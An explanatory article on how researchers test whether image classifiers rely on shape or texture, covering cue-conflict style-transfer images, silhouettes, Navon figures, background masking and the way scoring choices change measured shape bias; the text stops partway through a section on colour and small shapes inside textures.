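# Cue-conflict images, background swaps and Clever Hans tests: what they show about the features vision networks use

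## Why accuracy does not reveal which cues a classifier uses

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "airplane". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are chains of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example pictures. For each new picture, the network scores every class and gives the class with the highest score as its answer. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports the scores that one such network, ResNet-50, gave a photograph of a cat: 71.1% for tabby cat, 17.3% for grey fox and 3.3% for Siamese cat. The network had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that much of the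 research in this field uses.

ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network (CNN). A CNN slides small filters across the picture. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a bit of fur, and later layers combine these responses over increasingly large areas. The main alternative is the vision transformer (ViT), which divides the picture into a grid of square patches and uses self-attention to combine information from each patch with information from all the others, using weights that depend on what the patches contain.

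Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly. They measure this on a test set of pictures held back from training, so a network that had merely memorised its examples would do badly. But they normally create the training and test sets by splitting one collection at random. Any cue that distinguishes the classes in the training pictures therefore also distinguishes them in the test pictures, whether or not anybody meant the network to use it.

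A cue is any property of the image that carries information about the class, such as the object's shape, texture or colour, or the background behind it. Shape means the contours that describe the object's form. Texture means image content whose statistics stay roughly the same across a region, such as fur or many identical bottles side by side. Geirhos and colleagues use the word "feature" only for what the network has learned. This distinction is useful because a cue can be plainly visible in an image even if the network has learned no corresponding feature.

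### When cues agree

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. At least three rules could therefore solve the task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by location. All three give the same answers on test pictures from the same source, so accuracy on those pictures cannot show which rule the network uses. The network had learned location, and its performance fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared elsewhere. A CNN's design would have ruled out this shortcut, so which rule a network learns depends on its architecture as well as its data.

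Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) give a short proof of this point in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. Each picture has a colour *i* and a shape *j*, each with *L* possible values, and the training set contains only pictures in which *i* = *j*, labelled *i*. For example, every triangle is red and every square is blue. The weight settings that classify this training set without error include all those that classify every picture by colour and all those that classify every picture by shape. No setting belongs to both groups, because the two rules give a red square different labels. Perfect accuracy on the matched pictures therefore does not determine which of the error-free settings a network has.

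Pictures in which the cues disagree can show which cue a network uses. If colour and shape each take *L* values, a network that follows colour alone scores 100% over all combinations when the labels go by colour and 1/*L* when they go by shape, since the two cues agree in one combination out of *L*. Scimeca and colleagues ran this test on simple geometric symbols with *L* = 3, after training networks on pictures in which colour, scale, shape and orientation all agreed. A plain feed-forward network, a small CNN and a vision transformer all relied mainly on colour, with accuracy near 100% under colour labels. The feed-forward network and the transformer scored about 33.3% under the other labellings, as the proof predicts for a rule that uses one cue, while the CNN also picked up something of scale, shape and orientation. On photographs of faces, the networks favoured ethnicity over gender and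 age, but none of the three could account for their perfect accuracy on pictures in which the cues agreed. The networks had probably found another cue that nobody had labelled.

In real photograph collections the cues agree less perfectly, but they still overlap enough that accuracy does not reveal which ones a classifier uses. The 2020 article by Geirhos and colleagues describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. The token is a spurious cue, meaning that it predicts the label in the data but is not part of what the label means.

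A network can score fairly well on ImageNet without using an object's global shape. In their 2018 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues tested BagNets, CNNs that process an image only through small windows and so cannot detect the overall arrangement of an object. A BagNet with windows 9 pixels wide ranked the correct class among its top five for 70.0% of test images, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

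Networks with nearly the same accuracy can also differ widely in what they detect. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square pieces form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A network passes on a pair only if it names both objects, which it can tell apart only by how the pieces are arranged. A vision transformer with 76.35% accuracy on ImageNet passed on 23.61% of the pairs. SigLIP, a transformer of the same type trained on pictures together with text, had 74.96% accuracy and passed on 77.78%. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) describes two classifiers, ResNet and SWAG, that were both accurate on a task about glasses but relied on different features, including different spurious ones.

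A network can favour a cue that is easy to extract over one that predicts the label better, so knowing how well each cue predicts the label in the training data does not reveal which one the network uses. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained a small network on strings of ones and zeros that contained an easy cue, which a single layer can extract, and a difficult cue, which requires several layers. The difficult cue matched the label 90% of the time, but the network favoured the easy cue even when it matched only 80% of the time. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) uses the term availability for how easily a network can extract a cue from its input, and treats cue use as depending on both availability and predictive value.

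### What it can mean to use a cue

The statement that a classifier "uses shape" can mean several things, and a network can satisfy one of them while failing another.

*Preference* is which cue decides the answer when two cues compete. Measuring it requires an image whose cues indicate different classes. The result is always relative, which is the main complaint of Doshi and colleagues. The share of shape answers rises whether a network gets better at shape or worse at texture.

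*Reliance* is the amount by which performance falls when a cue is removed or stops being informative. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that it should be kept separate from preference, which is the cue a network follows when two cues conflict. A network may follow a cue because it is more salient in those particular images, even if it is not the better predictor. A network may also rely heavily on one cue in ordinary photographs but follow the other when the two conflict.

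*Sensitivity* is how well a network recognises the class from a given cue, without reference to any other cue. The anagram score measures sensitivity to the arrangement of parts. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) proposes a metric meant to capture both preference and sensitivity.

A cue can also be *encoded* inside the network without affecting the answer. To test for this, researchers freeze the network, record the numbers it computes at some layer, and train a linear classifier, called a decoder, to predict the cue from them. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Guessing would identify the shape 6.25% of the time. A decoder identified it 77.9% of the time from the convolutional layers of AlexNet, an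 early CNN, and 66.2% of the time from a late layer of ResNet-50. The networks themselves gave the shape class as their answer on 19.3% and 16.3% of the pictures, respectively. The comparison favors the decoders somewhat, because they had trained on pictures of this kind and the networks had not, but the gap is large.

Another experiment by Hermann and Lampinen shows that a successful decoder proves little by itself about which features a network uses. They gave an untrained AlexNet with random weights pictures of large letters made of small copies of another letter. Decoders recovered the large and small letters with more than 60% accuracy each, where chance was 4.3%. The network had not been trained for any task, so it was not using either letter for one.

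All four notions relate to the classifier's *decision rule*, which is its mapping from cues to answers, including how it weighs and combines the cues. Preference, reliance and sensitivity each partially measure this rule, while encoding concerns the information available to it.

### Two models that agree in every conflict

A constructed example makes the differences concrete. No real network is this simple. Suppose that a model scores each class by the formula

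class score = *a* × shape strength + *b* × texture strength

where the strengths refer to that class's own shape and texture and run from 0 (absent) to 1 (full). The model answers with the highest-scoring class, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as recognition. (Burgert and colleagues apply a similar threshold to real networks, counting a prediction as correct only above 0.5.) Model P has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 1.0. Model Q has *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 1.0.

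| Picture | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Cat shape, cat texture | cat 1.9; answers cat | cat 1.1; answers cat |
| Cat shape, elephant texture | cat 0.9, elephant 1.0; answers elephant | cat 0.1, elephant 1.0; answers elephant |
| Cat shape, no texture | cat 0.9; answers cat | cat 0.1; no recognition |
| Cat texture, no shape | cat 1.0; answers cat | cat 1.0; answers cat |
| Cat shape, elephant texture at half strength | cat 0.9, elephant 0.5; answers cat | cat 0.1, elephant 0.5; answers elephant |

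On ordinary pictures, where the cues agree, both models are always right. When the cues conflict at full strength, both always answer by texture. A thousand such pictures would produce identical records, and an experimenter with only those records would call P and Q equally biased towards texture. Yet P can recognise a cat without any texture, which Q cannot do. With the texture at half strength, P answers by shape, while Q still answers "elephant" from the texture. P answers by texture only when the texture is above nine tenths of full strength. Q never answers by shape at any texture strength, since shape adds at most 0.1 to a score. One conflict test cannot separate the two models because it shows which cue weighs more but not by how much.

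Removing a cue can also fail to reveal that a model uses it. Neither model loses accuracy when shape is removed, so measured reliance on shape is zero for both. P's measured reliance on texture is also zero, but P still uses these cues. Either can substitute for the other, so its accuracy would fall only if both were removed at once.

Q also encodes shape, although its answers never follow it. In the full-strength conflict, it gives the elephant 1.0, the cat 0.1 and every other class 0, so the second-highest score always identifies the shape class.

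Even together, a conflict test and a removal test would not determine the decision rule. A model might use texture whenever any is present and shape only when there is none. It would give the same answers as P on the first four pictures in the table but differ on the last, which it would label elephant. Distinguishing it from P requires pictures with cues of intermediate strength.

Researchers can use four designs to break the agreement between cues. In a conflict test, they combine cues from two different classes in one picture, as Geirhos and colleagues did in 2018 with the shape of one object and the texture of another, and record which cue the network's answers match. In a removal test, they suppress one cue and measure how much accuracy the network loses. In background replacement, they keep the object and change the scene. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*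 (2024) uses a landbird against water as its running example. To inspect explanations, researchers use a method that marks the parts of a picture that contributed to the score, and look for parts that should be irrelevant, such as a photographer's tag.

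## Images that combine one object's shape with another's texture

The best-known cue-conflict test uses images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of these images for their 2018 paper, including a cat with elephant skin, and showed them to networks and people. ResNet-50's three highest scores for the cat image were 63.9% for Indian elephant, 26.4% for indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% for black swan.

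### Choosing the objects and textures

The pictures cover 16 everyday categories: five kinds of animal, such as cats and elephants; five kinds of vehicle, such as trucks and airplanes; and six other man-made objects, such as bottles and clocks. For each category, Geirhos and colleagues collected ten colour pictures of a single object on a white background and three pictures of a texture, or 160 objects and 48 textures in total. An animal's texture was usually a patch of skin or fur that filled the frame. A bottle has no comparable surface, so they used a photograph of many bottles next to each other. So a texture in this test can contain small, complete shapes if they repeat across the picture.

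The cue-conflict images combine only pictures that four CNNs trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) all classified correctly. If a network could not recognise elephant skin by itself, its classification of a cat with elephant skin would reveal little about which cue it relies on more. This selection ensured that every network could recognise each texture alone, but not each shape alone, because the object pictures contained the object's own texture as well as its shape.

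### Merging the two pictures

Geirhos and colleagues combined the pictures by iterative style transfer, a technique that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge published in 2016. It generates a new picture whose layout resembles one picture, the content image, and whose surface statistics resemble another, the style image. The technique measures both kinds of resemblance with a trained CNN, which in the original method is VGG-19, a deeper version of VGG-16.

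When a picture passes through VGG-19, every filter produces a grid of numbers, which are high where the filter's pattern occurs. To measure content, the method takes the grids from one fairly deep layer and compares them with those of the content image, position by position:

content loss = average over all filters *i* and positions *k* of (*F*ᵢₖ − *P*ᵢₖ)²

Here *F*ᵢₖ is the response of filter *i* at position *k* in the new picture, and *P*ᵢₖ is its response at the same position in the content image. The loss is small only if the cat's ear produces similar responses in the same place in both images.

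Style requires a measure that ignores place. The method uses the Gram matrix, a table with one row and one column for each filter in a layer. *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* (2016) gives a definition that amounts to this, with *M* as the number of positions:

*G*ᵢⱼ = (1/*M*) Σₖ *F*ᵢₖ *F*ⱼₖ

Each entry is the product of two filters' responses at the same position, averaged over the whole picture. *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2016) describes this as how often the two features appear together.

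The matrix preserves which features occur together, such as the dark lines and grey patches in wrinkled skin, but not where on the animal they occur. Suppose that, across four positions in an image, a filter for dark lines responds 1, 1, 0, 0 and a filter for grey patches responds 1, 0, 1, 0. Both respond only at the first position, so their entry in the matrix is 1/4. Shuffling the positions while keeping each pair of responses together leaves the entry at 1/4. Moving the grey patches to the third and fourth positions while the lines stay where they are lowers it to 0.

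*Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (2017) proves that matching Gram matrices is equivalent to minimising a particular case of the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. On this account, style transfer treats the responses at different positions as a sample and makes the new picture's sample resemble the style image's. It therefore carries over texture in the sense defined earlier.

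The style loss adds up the squared differences between the Gram matrices of the new picture and those of the style image, over five layers from shallow to deep. The method then minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = *α* × content loss + *β* × style loss

*Neural Style Representations and the Large-Scale Classification of Artistic Style* (2016) describes a procedure that starts from white noise and uses an optimiser to adjust the pixels step by step to reduce the total loss. The weights *α* and *β* set how strongly each cue comes through. No choice of weights is neutral, since the constructed Model P changed its answer when the texture was weaker. Because the Gram matrix averages over every position, the method also puts the elephant's skin texture in the white area around the cat.

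The 160 objects and 48 textures allow 7,680 combinations. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 pictures, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, which was few enough for one person to view in a session. In 80 of these, shape and texture came from the same category, so they calculated the score from only the 1,200 pictures where the two conflicted.

### How people and networks answered

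Many ImageNet classes are much narrower than "cat" or "dog". Geirhos and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to map these classes to the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

Ten people each saw all 1,280 pictures in 47 minutes. Each trial began with a small square, shown for 300 milliseconds to fix the participant's gaze. The picture then appeared for 300 milliseconds according to the paper's main text, or 200 according to its appendix. A mask of visual noise followed for 200 milliseconds to limit the visual system's feedback processing, which the networks lack. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. They were told to choose the object category they saw and that there was "no right or wrong answer".

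The score, shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape-class answers / (shape-class answers + texture-class answers)

| Observer | Shape class | Texture class |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

People gave about 23 shape answers for every texture answer. ResNet-50 gave about 3.5 texture answers for every shape answer, but AlexNet gave only 1.3, so the networks' texture bias ranged from slight to strong. The appendix reports similar results for a very deep network, a very wide one and a very compact one, and for a network trained on another photograph collection, Open Images. However, training ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings raised its shape bias to 81%.

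Many answers matched neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. Hermann and colleagues tested their own ResNet-50 on the same pictures. It chose the shape class on 11.7%, the texture class on 48.4% and another class on the remaining 39.9%. Its shape bias was 19.5%, because that measure counts only the answers that matched one of the two cues. A shape bias of about 20% therefore does not mean that the network followed texture in four pictures out of five.

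The neutral wording of the instructions is unlikely to explain people's 95.9% shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues showed the same images to two more groups of ten people. They told one group to ignore the texture and click on the shape, and its answers were almost identical to those given under neutral instructions. They told the other group to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but it still showed a substantial shape bias. People apparently follow shape by default and find it hard to stop.

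### Silhouettes and edge drawings without a conflict

Geirhos and colleagues also ran a simpler test for shape by removing the texture from the same 160 objects, using different participants. People and networks recognised nearly all the original pictures, which had been selected to ensure that the networks would, and both did equally well when the pictures were grey. When the object was filled in black, the networks did far worse than people, and the gap was even wider when only the edges were left.

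Geirhos and colleagues saw a confound in this apparently direct evidence that the networks make little use of shape. Networks tend to perform badly under domain shift, a change in the overall statistics of the images between training and testing. These networks were trained on photographs, without any line drawings, so they might have failed because of that shift. Conflict images, they argued, have more natural statistics. That is true compared with edge drawings, but a cat with elephant skin is also unlike anything in ImageNet, which may partly explain the large share of answers that match neither cue.

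Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, found support for the worry about domain shift. They showed VGG-19 forty silhouettes, half of animals and half of manufactured objects. The correct class was among the network's top five answers for 20 of them in black on white, 9 in red on white, 7 in white on black, and 3 when only the outline remained. The bounding contour was the same each time, so the amount of shape information cannot explain the differences. Testing only the outlines would have suggested that VGG-19 could recognize almost none of these shapes.

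Photographs of glass figurines keep an object's shape but remove its usual surface, without looking like drawings. Baker and colleagues tested VGG-19 on 20 of them. Its top prediction was wrong for all 20, and the correct class was among its top five for only two. But glass is itself a strong cue. Common wrong predictions were "goblet", "vase" and "water jug", so the photographs unintentionally set shape against material.

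### Texture confined to the object

Baker and colleagues also made images with conflicting shape and texture, using a cruder method than style transfer. They filled each of the same forty silhouettes with texture from a photograph of a different object, which gave a teapot with the surface of a golf ball and a camel with the stripes of a zebra. These images keep the object's exact outline, confine the texture within it, and remove all of the object's inner detail. Style transfer doesn't control how far the texture spreads or how much inner detail survives, so the cat in elephant skin still has recognisable eyes.

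VGG-19's first answer matched the shape on 5 of the 40 pictures, the texture on 4, and neither on the other 31. For the airplane with otter fur, for example, its top three answers were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". On these first answers, the shape-bias formula would give 5/9, or 56%, but from only nine pictures. Baker and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities that the network assigned to the two classes on every picture. The texture class was more probable on 23 pictures and the shape class on 17. This split is far more even than that of the closely related VGG-16 on the style-transfer images, which was 82.8% texture to 17.2% shape.

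Although the overall total was nearly even, the shape class had the higher probability on 14 of 20 pictures for manufactured objects and only 3 of 20 for animals. The average probability of the texture class was similar for the two groups, at 3.2% for manufactured objects and 3.7% for animals. The average for the shape class was 17.9% for manufactured objects and 1.8% for animals. The groups therefore differed in how well the network recognised the shapes, not in how strongly it responded to the textures. Baker and colleagues suggest several explanations. Sofas and guitars come in many surfaces, so a network may learn to discount their texture, whereas an animal's outline changes with its pose. Alternatively, the network may detect only local pieces of contour, such as the claw of a hammer, which identify tools better than they identify animals.

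They tested the last idea on six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised. When they rearranged the parts, which kept most local curves but destroyed the overall form, the network still had the right class in its top five for five of the six. People who saw the rearranged figures for one second named 23% of them. When the researchers instead gave the outlines a sawtooth edge, which kept the overall form, the network got none of the six right and people named 92%. The experiment used only six pictures and one network, but the contrast is large. It also makes any conflict score harder to interpret, because a network can give the shape-class answer from a few local contours without using the object's global shape.

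Geirhos and colleagues ran their own version of the filled-silhouette test, with 32 people, as a check on style transfer. People again favoured shape and the networks again favoured texture, but less strongly than with style transfer, so the size of the bias evidently depends on the method. They considered these results harder to interpret because, in their view, filled silhouettes separate shape from texture less clearly than style transfer does.

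### Large letters made of small ones

Fur and a cat's outline differ so much that a network might detect one more easily simply because it is a stronger signal in the picture. Navon figures remove this difference by using letters for both cues. Each figure is a large letter built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of S's. The large letter serves as the shape and the small letter as the texture, so the cues differ only in scale. The psychologist David Navon introduced these figures in the 1970s to study how people process a whole figure and its parts, and found that people process the large letter faster.

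Hermann and colleagues drew large letters made of small copies of a different letter. They used every pair of letters at five positions, 3,250 pictures in all, and tilted each picture by up to 45 degrees. ImageNet has no classes for letters, so a network trained on it cannot show which letter it favors by naming one. They therefore trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on the pictures, either to name the large letter or to name the small one, and compared how easily the networks learned each task. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and training time to learn the large letter.

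Nobody knows how much of the original shape or texture can be recovered from style-transfer images, so a difference in learning speed could come from the images. Navon figures avoid this problem because their lowest possible error is known and is the same for both tasks. The result counts against the idea that convolution inherently makes shape hard to learn, and Hermann and colleagues instead trace the bias to training on ImageNet. The figures do not measure which cue an ImageNet-trained network follows on a picture of an object.

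### Rendered objects with their shading intact

Filling an object's silhouette with texture removes its original surface, its shading and the shadows that one part casts on another. The shading and shadows carry information about the object's three-dimensional form. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) preserved these cues by starting from computer models instead of photographs. They gave 100 models in ten categories plain white surfaces and rendered each from 12 directions. They then multiplied the brightness of each view by the colours of a texture picture, which gave the object a new surface but kept its original shading. Combining the 1,200 views with 100 textures produced 120,000 pictures. They also made a second version of each picture from a flat silhouette, with the same outline and texture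 but no shading.

They tested five networks: three versions of ResNet-50 with different training, a vision transformer, and SWIN, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. With the outline alone, the networks named the shape on 35% of pictures and the texture on 27%, and their average shape bias was 56%. Adding shading raised the average to 70%. The ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56% without shading and 69% with it, compared with the 22.1% that Geirhos and colleagues measured for the same architecture. The two studies used different objects and scored different sets of categories, so the texture method cannot account for the whole difference. The comparison between shaded and flat pictures is cleaner because only the shading changed.

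It is less clear that shading made the networks use *shape* more. Cutler and colleagues compared familiar views of an object, from the front or the side, with unfamiliar views from behind. Shading helped people only in unfamiliar views, where their accuracy rose from 85% to 94%. This would be expected if people use shadows to work out a form when the outline is ambiguous. The networks gained more in familiar views, by 12 percentage points compared with 8 in unfamiliar ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that the networks treat shading as another surface pattern, which matches the patterns on objects of that class in their training photographs. If so, part of the increase in shape bias comes from a texture-like cue that agrees with the shape.

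The same study also tested 125 students, but told them to name the shape in one block and the texture in another. Their accuracy therefore measures sensitivity to each cue, while the networks' free answers measure preference. The students named 87% of the flat shapes correctly. Cutler and colleagues point out that the networks would fall short of this even if every texture answer counted as a shape answer, since the two together come to about 61%. Competition from texture therefore cannot explain the whole gap, because many of the networks' answers matched neither the shape nor the texture.

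Poor sensitivity in the layers before the output does not explain all of it either. When Cutler and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the vision transformer on the shaded pictures, with shape as the correct answer, it named the shape on 97.7% of them, up from 62%. The earlier layers were unchanged, so they already encoded enough to tell these ten shapes apart.

### Macaques and the human comparison

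Macaques, whose visual system often serves as a model of the human one, do not always follow shape on the style-transfer images, so the large difference between people and ImageNet networks may not reflect a general difference between biological and machine vision. In a conference abstract, *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, Zaidi and Kar (2024) trained two macaques to choose between pairs of object categories in ordinary photographs, then showed them images from Geirhos and colleagues' set. When shape and texture agreed, the monkeys' accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.89. When they conflicted, accuracy varied widely with the pairing and dropped to 0.14 for elephant shapes with chair texture. Guessing between two options would give about 0.5, so the monkeys regularly chose against the shape in that pairing.

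Zaidi and Kar conclude only that macaques' use of shape depends on context and is less robust than people's. Results from two animals and one extreme pairing are not enough to show that the species is biased towards texture. Brain recordings also suggest such a bias. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports that responses in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects, grouped pictures by texture more consistently than by shape. That study used different images and measured neural responses rather than the animals' choices. Still, the 95.9% result comes from people and cannot be generalised to primates as a whole.

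### The narrowest reading of the original scores

Geirhos and colleagues tested four ImageNet-trained CNNs and ten people on 1,200 style-transfer images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another. When an answer matched one of those two classes, the CNNs chose the texture class more often than the shape class, while the people almost always chose the shape class.

Geirhos and colleagues also propose a broader "texture hypothesis", that textures matter more than global shapes when CNNs recognise objects. This claim covers recognition in general, including ordinary photographs in which the cues agree, and the shape-bias scores alone do not establish it. A ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 22.1% could resemble either of the constructed Models P and Q, but only P can recognise a cat by its shape alone.

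## How image construction and scoring affect measured shape bias

ResNet-50's shape bias of 22.1% depends partly on how Geirhos and colleagues made their images and counted the answers. Other researchers have since varied both. Changing how answers are counted leaves ResNet-50 biased toward texture, but removing the texture around the object can make it slightly biased toward shape.

### Answers that match neither cue

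In the test by Hermann and colleagues, the shape-bias formula excluded 39.9% of ResNet-50's answers. Their figures imply that it excluded 32.3% of VGG-16's and 41.8% of AlexNet's, so two networks' scores can be based on different images.

Dropping answers that match neither cue, such as "bird" for a cat with elephant skin, makes sense because counting them against shape would confuse a network's preference with how recognisable the picture is. Geirhos and colleagues also plotted the share of answers they kept beside the main result. But the kept answers may be a biased sample, since a network may match one of the cues mainly when that cue happens to be clear. If ResNet-50 had also been forced to choose between the two cues on the dropped pictures, its score could have been anywhere from 11.7% to 51.6%.

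Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, used a procedure that forces a choice between shape and texture on every trial. They adapted it from experiments in which a child sees a new object with a made-up name, such as "dax", and decides which of two other objects has the same name. One has the same shape as the first object and the other has the same texture. To test a network, they used three conflict images: an anchor, a shape match and a texture match. They compared the outputs of the network's second-to-last layer for these images, and counted the match whose output was more similar to the anchor's as the network's choice.

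On the original conflict images, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 matched images by shape in only 2% of trials. This figure measures similarity inside the network, while the 22.1% measures class answers, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the result makes it unlikely that dropping answers created the texture bias.

Researchers also differ in how they combine the answers they keep, so two papers can report different shape biases for identical answers. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses the same formula but usually reports the median score across categories. If three categories had scores of 10%, 20% and 90%, the median would be 20% and the mean 40%.

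### Two percentages behind one ratio

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues object that shape bias, as a ratio, does not show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gives the shape class on 8% of pictures and the texture class on 2% has a shape bias of 80%. So does a network that gives the shape class on 80% and the texture class on 20%.

The experiments of Hermann and colleagues include milder cases. They trained several versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures altered in various ways, such as by Sobel filtering, which emphasises edges.

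| Training pictures | Shape class | Texture class | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% |
| Some rotated by quarter turns | 10.8% | 45.1% | 19.4% |
| Some Sobel-filtered | 12.8% | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Several alterations combined, longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% |

Sobel filtering raised the shape-bias score by 5.3 percentage points, but shape answers rose by only 1.1 points. The fall in texture answers alone would have raised the score to 23.1%. Rotation reduced both kinds of answer but barely changed their ratio. The last network gave more than three times as many shape answers as the first, so a rise in shape bias can also reflect an increase in shape answers.

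Reporting both percentages beside the ratio, as Hermann and colleagues do, answers most of this objection. The percentages still don't measure sensitivity to each cue, because each picture gets only one answer and the cues compete for it. For example, the constructed Model P would give no shape answers to full-strength conflicts, although it recognises every shape shown alone.

### Sixteen categories or a thousand classes

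Geirhos and colleagues ignored any ImageNet class outside their 16 categories. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network whose three highest scores are for "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", in that order. Rabbits are not among the 16 categories, so the recorded answer would be "cat".

The restriction has a large effect on accuracy. Averaged over CNNs trained on ImageNet, Kim and colleagues report that the network's answer matched the shape on 4% of pictures and the texture on 21% when all labels counted. With the restricted set, the averages were 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the shape-bias formula gives

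all labels: 4 / (4 + 21) = 16%

restricted labels: 20 / (20 + 30) = 40%

This calculation is only an illustration. The paper does not report 16% and 40% as scores, and a ratio of averages can differ greatly from the scores of individual networks. ResNet-50's shape bias was 22.2% with restricted labels and 19.4% with all labels (17.8% in another table of the same paper), and VGG-16's was 11.3% with restricted labels and 9.9% with all labels. The restricted list therefore slightly understates these two networks' preference for texture. InceptionV3, a later CNN, showed the opposite pattern, with a shape bias of 50.4% with restricted labels and 55.8% with all labels.

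The restriction makes the comparison with people fairer, because people in the experiment could choose only from 16 icons. A network with 1,000 possible answers would have had many more ways to miss both cues. Counting all labels describes what the network would do in ordinary use.

Reducing 1,000 classes to 16 categories also requires a rule for combining the classes in each category. According to Tartaglini and colleagues, the original procedure averages their probabilities. Burgert and colleagues add the probabilities in their own experiments, and Doshi and colleagues use the highest raw score among the classes for the anagrams. Suppose that 100 classes count as "dog" and share 50% of the probability, while two count as "elephant" and share 10%. Dog scores higher if the probabilities are added (50% to 10%), but elephant scores higher if they are averaged (5% to 0.5%). The categories in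 this test contain different numbers of ImageNet classes, so the rule can decide the answer when neither cue produces a confident response.

### Texture outside the object

Burgert and colleagues argue that style transfer unfairly favours texture by spreading it over the background. They reason that a CNN adds up local evidence across positions, and the texture appears at more positions than the object does.

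Tartaglini and colleagues tested the effect of the background directly by laying a white mask over everything outside the object in the original conflict images. They increased the mask's opacity, *α*, in six equal steps from 0 (image unchanged) to 1 (background completely white). Kim and colleagues describe the resulting images as silhouettes filled with texture and criticize them for neglecting local shape. But the mask did not alter the inside of the object, so any eyes or wheels that had survived style transfer were still there.

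All the networks chose the shape match more often as the background faded. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 rose from 2% to slightly above half. Three other networks reached 70–80%: a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a transformer called CLIP trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and a CNN trained on video from a camera worn by a young child. A ResNet-50 trained without labels by a method called DINO reached nearly 100%. Tartaglini and colleagues found a very similar pattern when they tested the networks trained with labels using the original scoring, so the rise does not come from their procedure alone.

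An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also preferred shape, which makes the absolute scores harder to interpret. In these trials, the anchor and its shape match came from the same photograph of an object, so their outlines coincided exactly, and with a white background they also shared every background pixel. To reduce this overlap, Tartaglini and colleagues shrank the objects and placed them at random positions. The scores then varied more between networks but stayed above chance. In a further experiment with unfamiliar shapes and textures, networks chose shape less often overall, but trained networks did so more often than untrained ones. Training therefore contributes to the shape preference, but a score above 50% in this procedure does not by itself show that a network has learned to recognise objects by shape.

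Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks on the original and the masked images, using a version of the score that adjusts for each network's basic accuracy on shape. Masking the background raised scores consistently and substantially. It raised the scores of ordinary networks by about as much as training on repainted pictures, known as stylised training, raised scores on the original images.

Doshi and colleagues reason that masking should not affect a score that reflects how a network represents shape. That is a fair requirement for a measure of sensitivity, but a measure of preference should depend on the strength of the competing cues. Model P, for example, switches from texture to shape when the texture weakens, although the model has not changed. Masking also strengthens the shape cue, because the object's outline now stands against plain white instead of having the same texture on both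 sides, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the amount of texture. It does show that 22.1% is not a fixed property of ResNet-50.

Part of the original finding still holds. Geirhos and colleagues' filled silhouettes also had a white background, and their CNNs still favoured texture on them, though less strongly. Even in Tartaglini and colleagues' result, ResNet-50 was close to an even split between shape and texture, far from the 95.9% shape bias that people showed on the original images.

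### Colour and small shapes inside the texture

A network that chooses the texture class may not be responding to texture alone, because the texture pictures also contain colour and local shape, as Burgert and colleagues point out. They show a boat merged with a "chair" texture in which contours and parts of chairs remain visible. A network that answers "chair" could be responding to those small contours.

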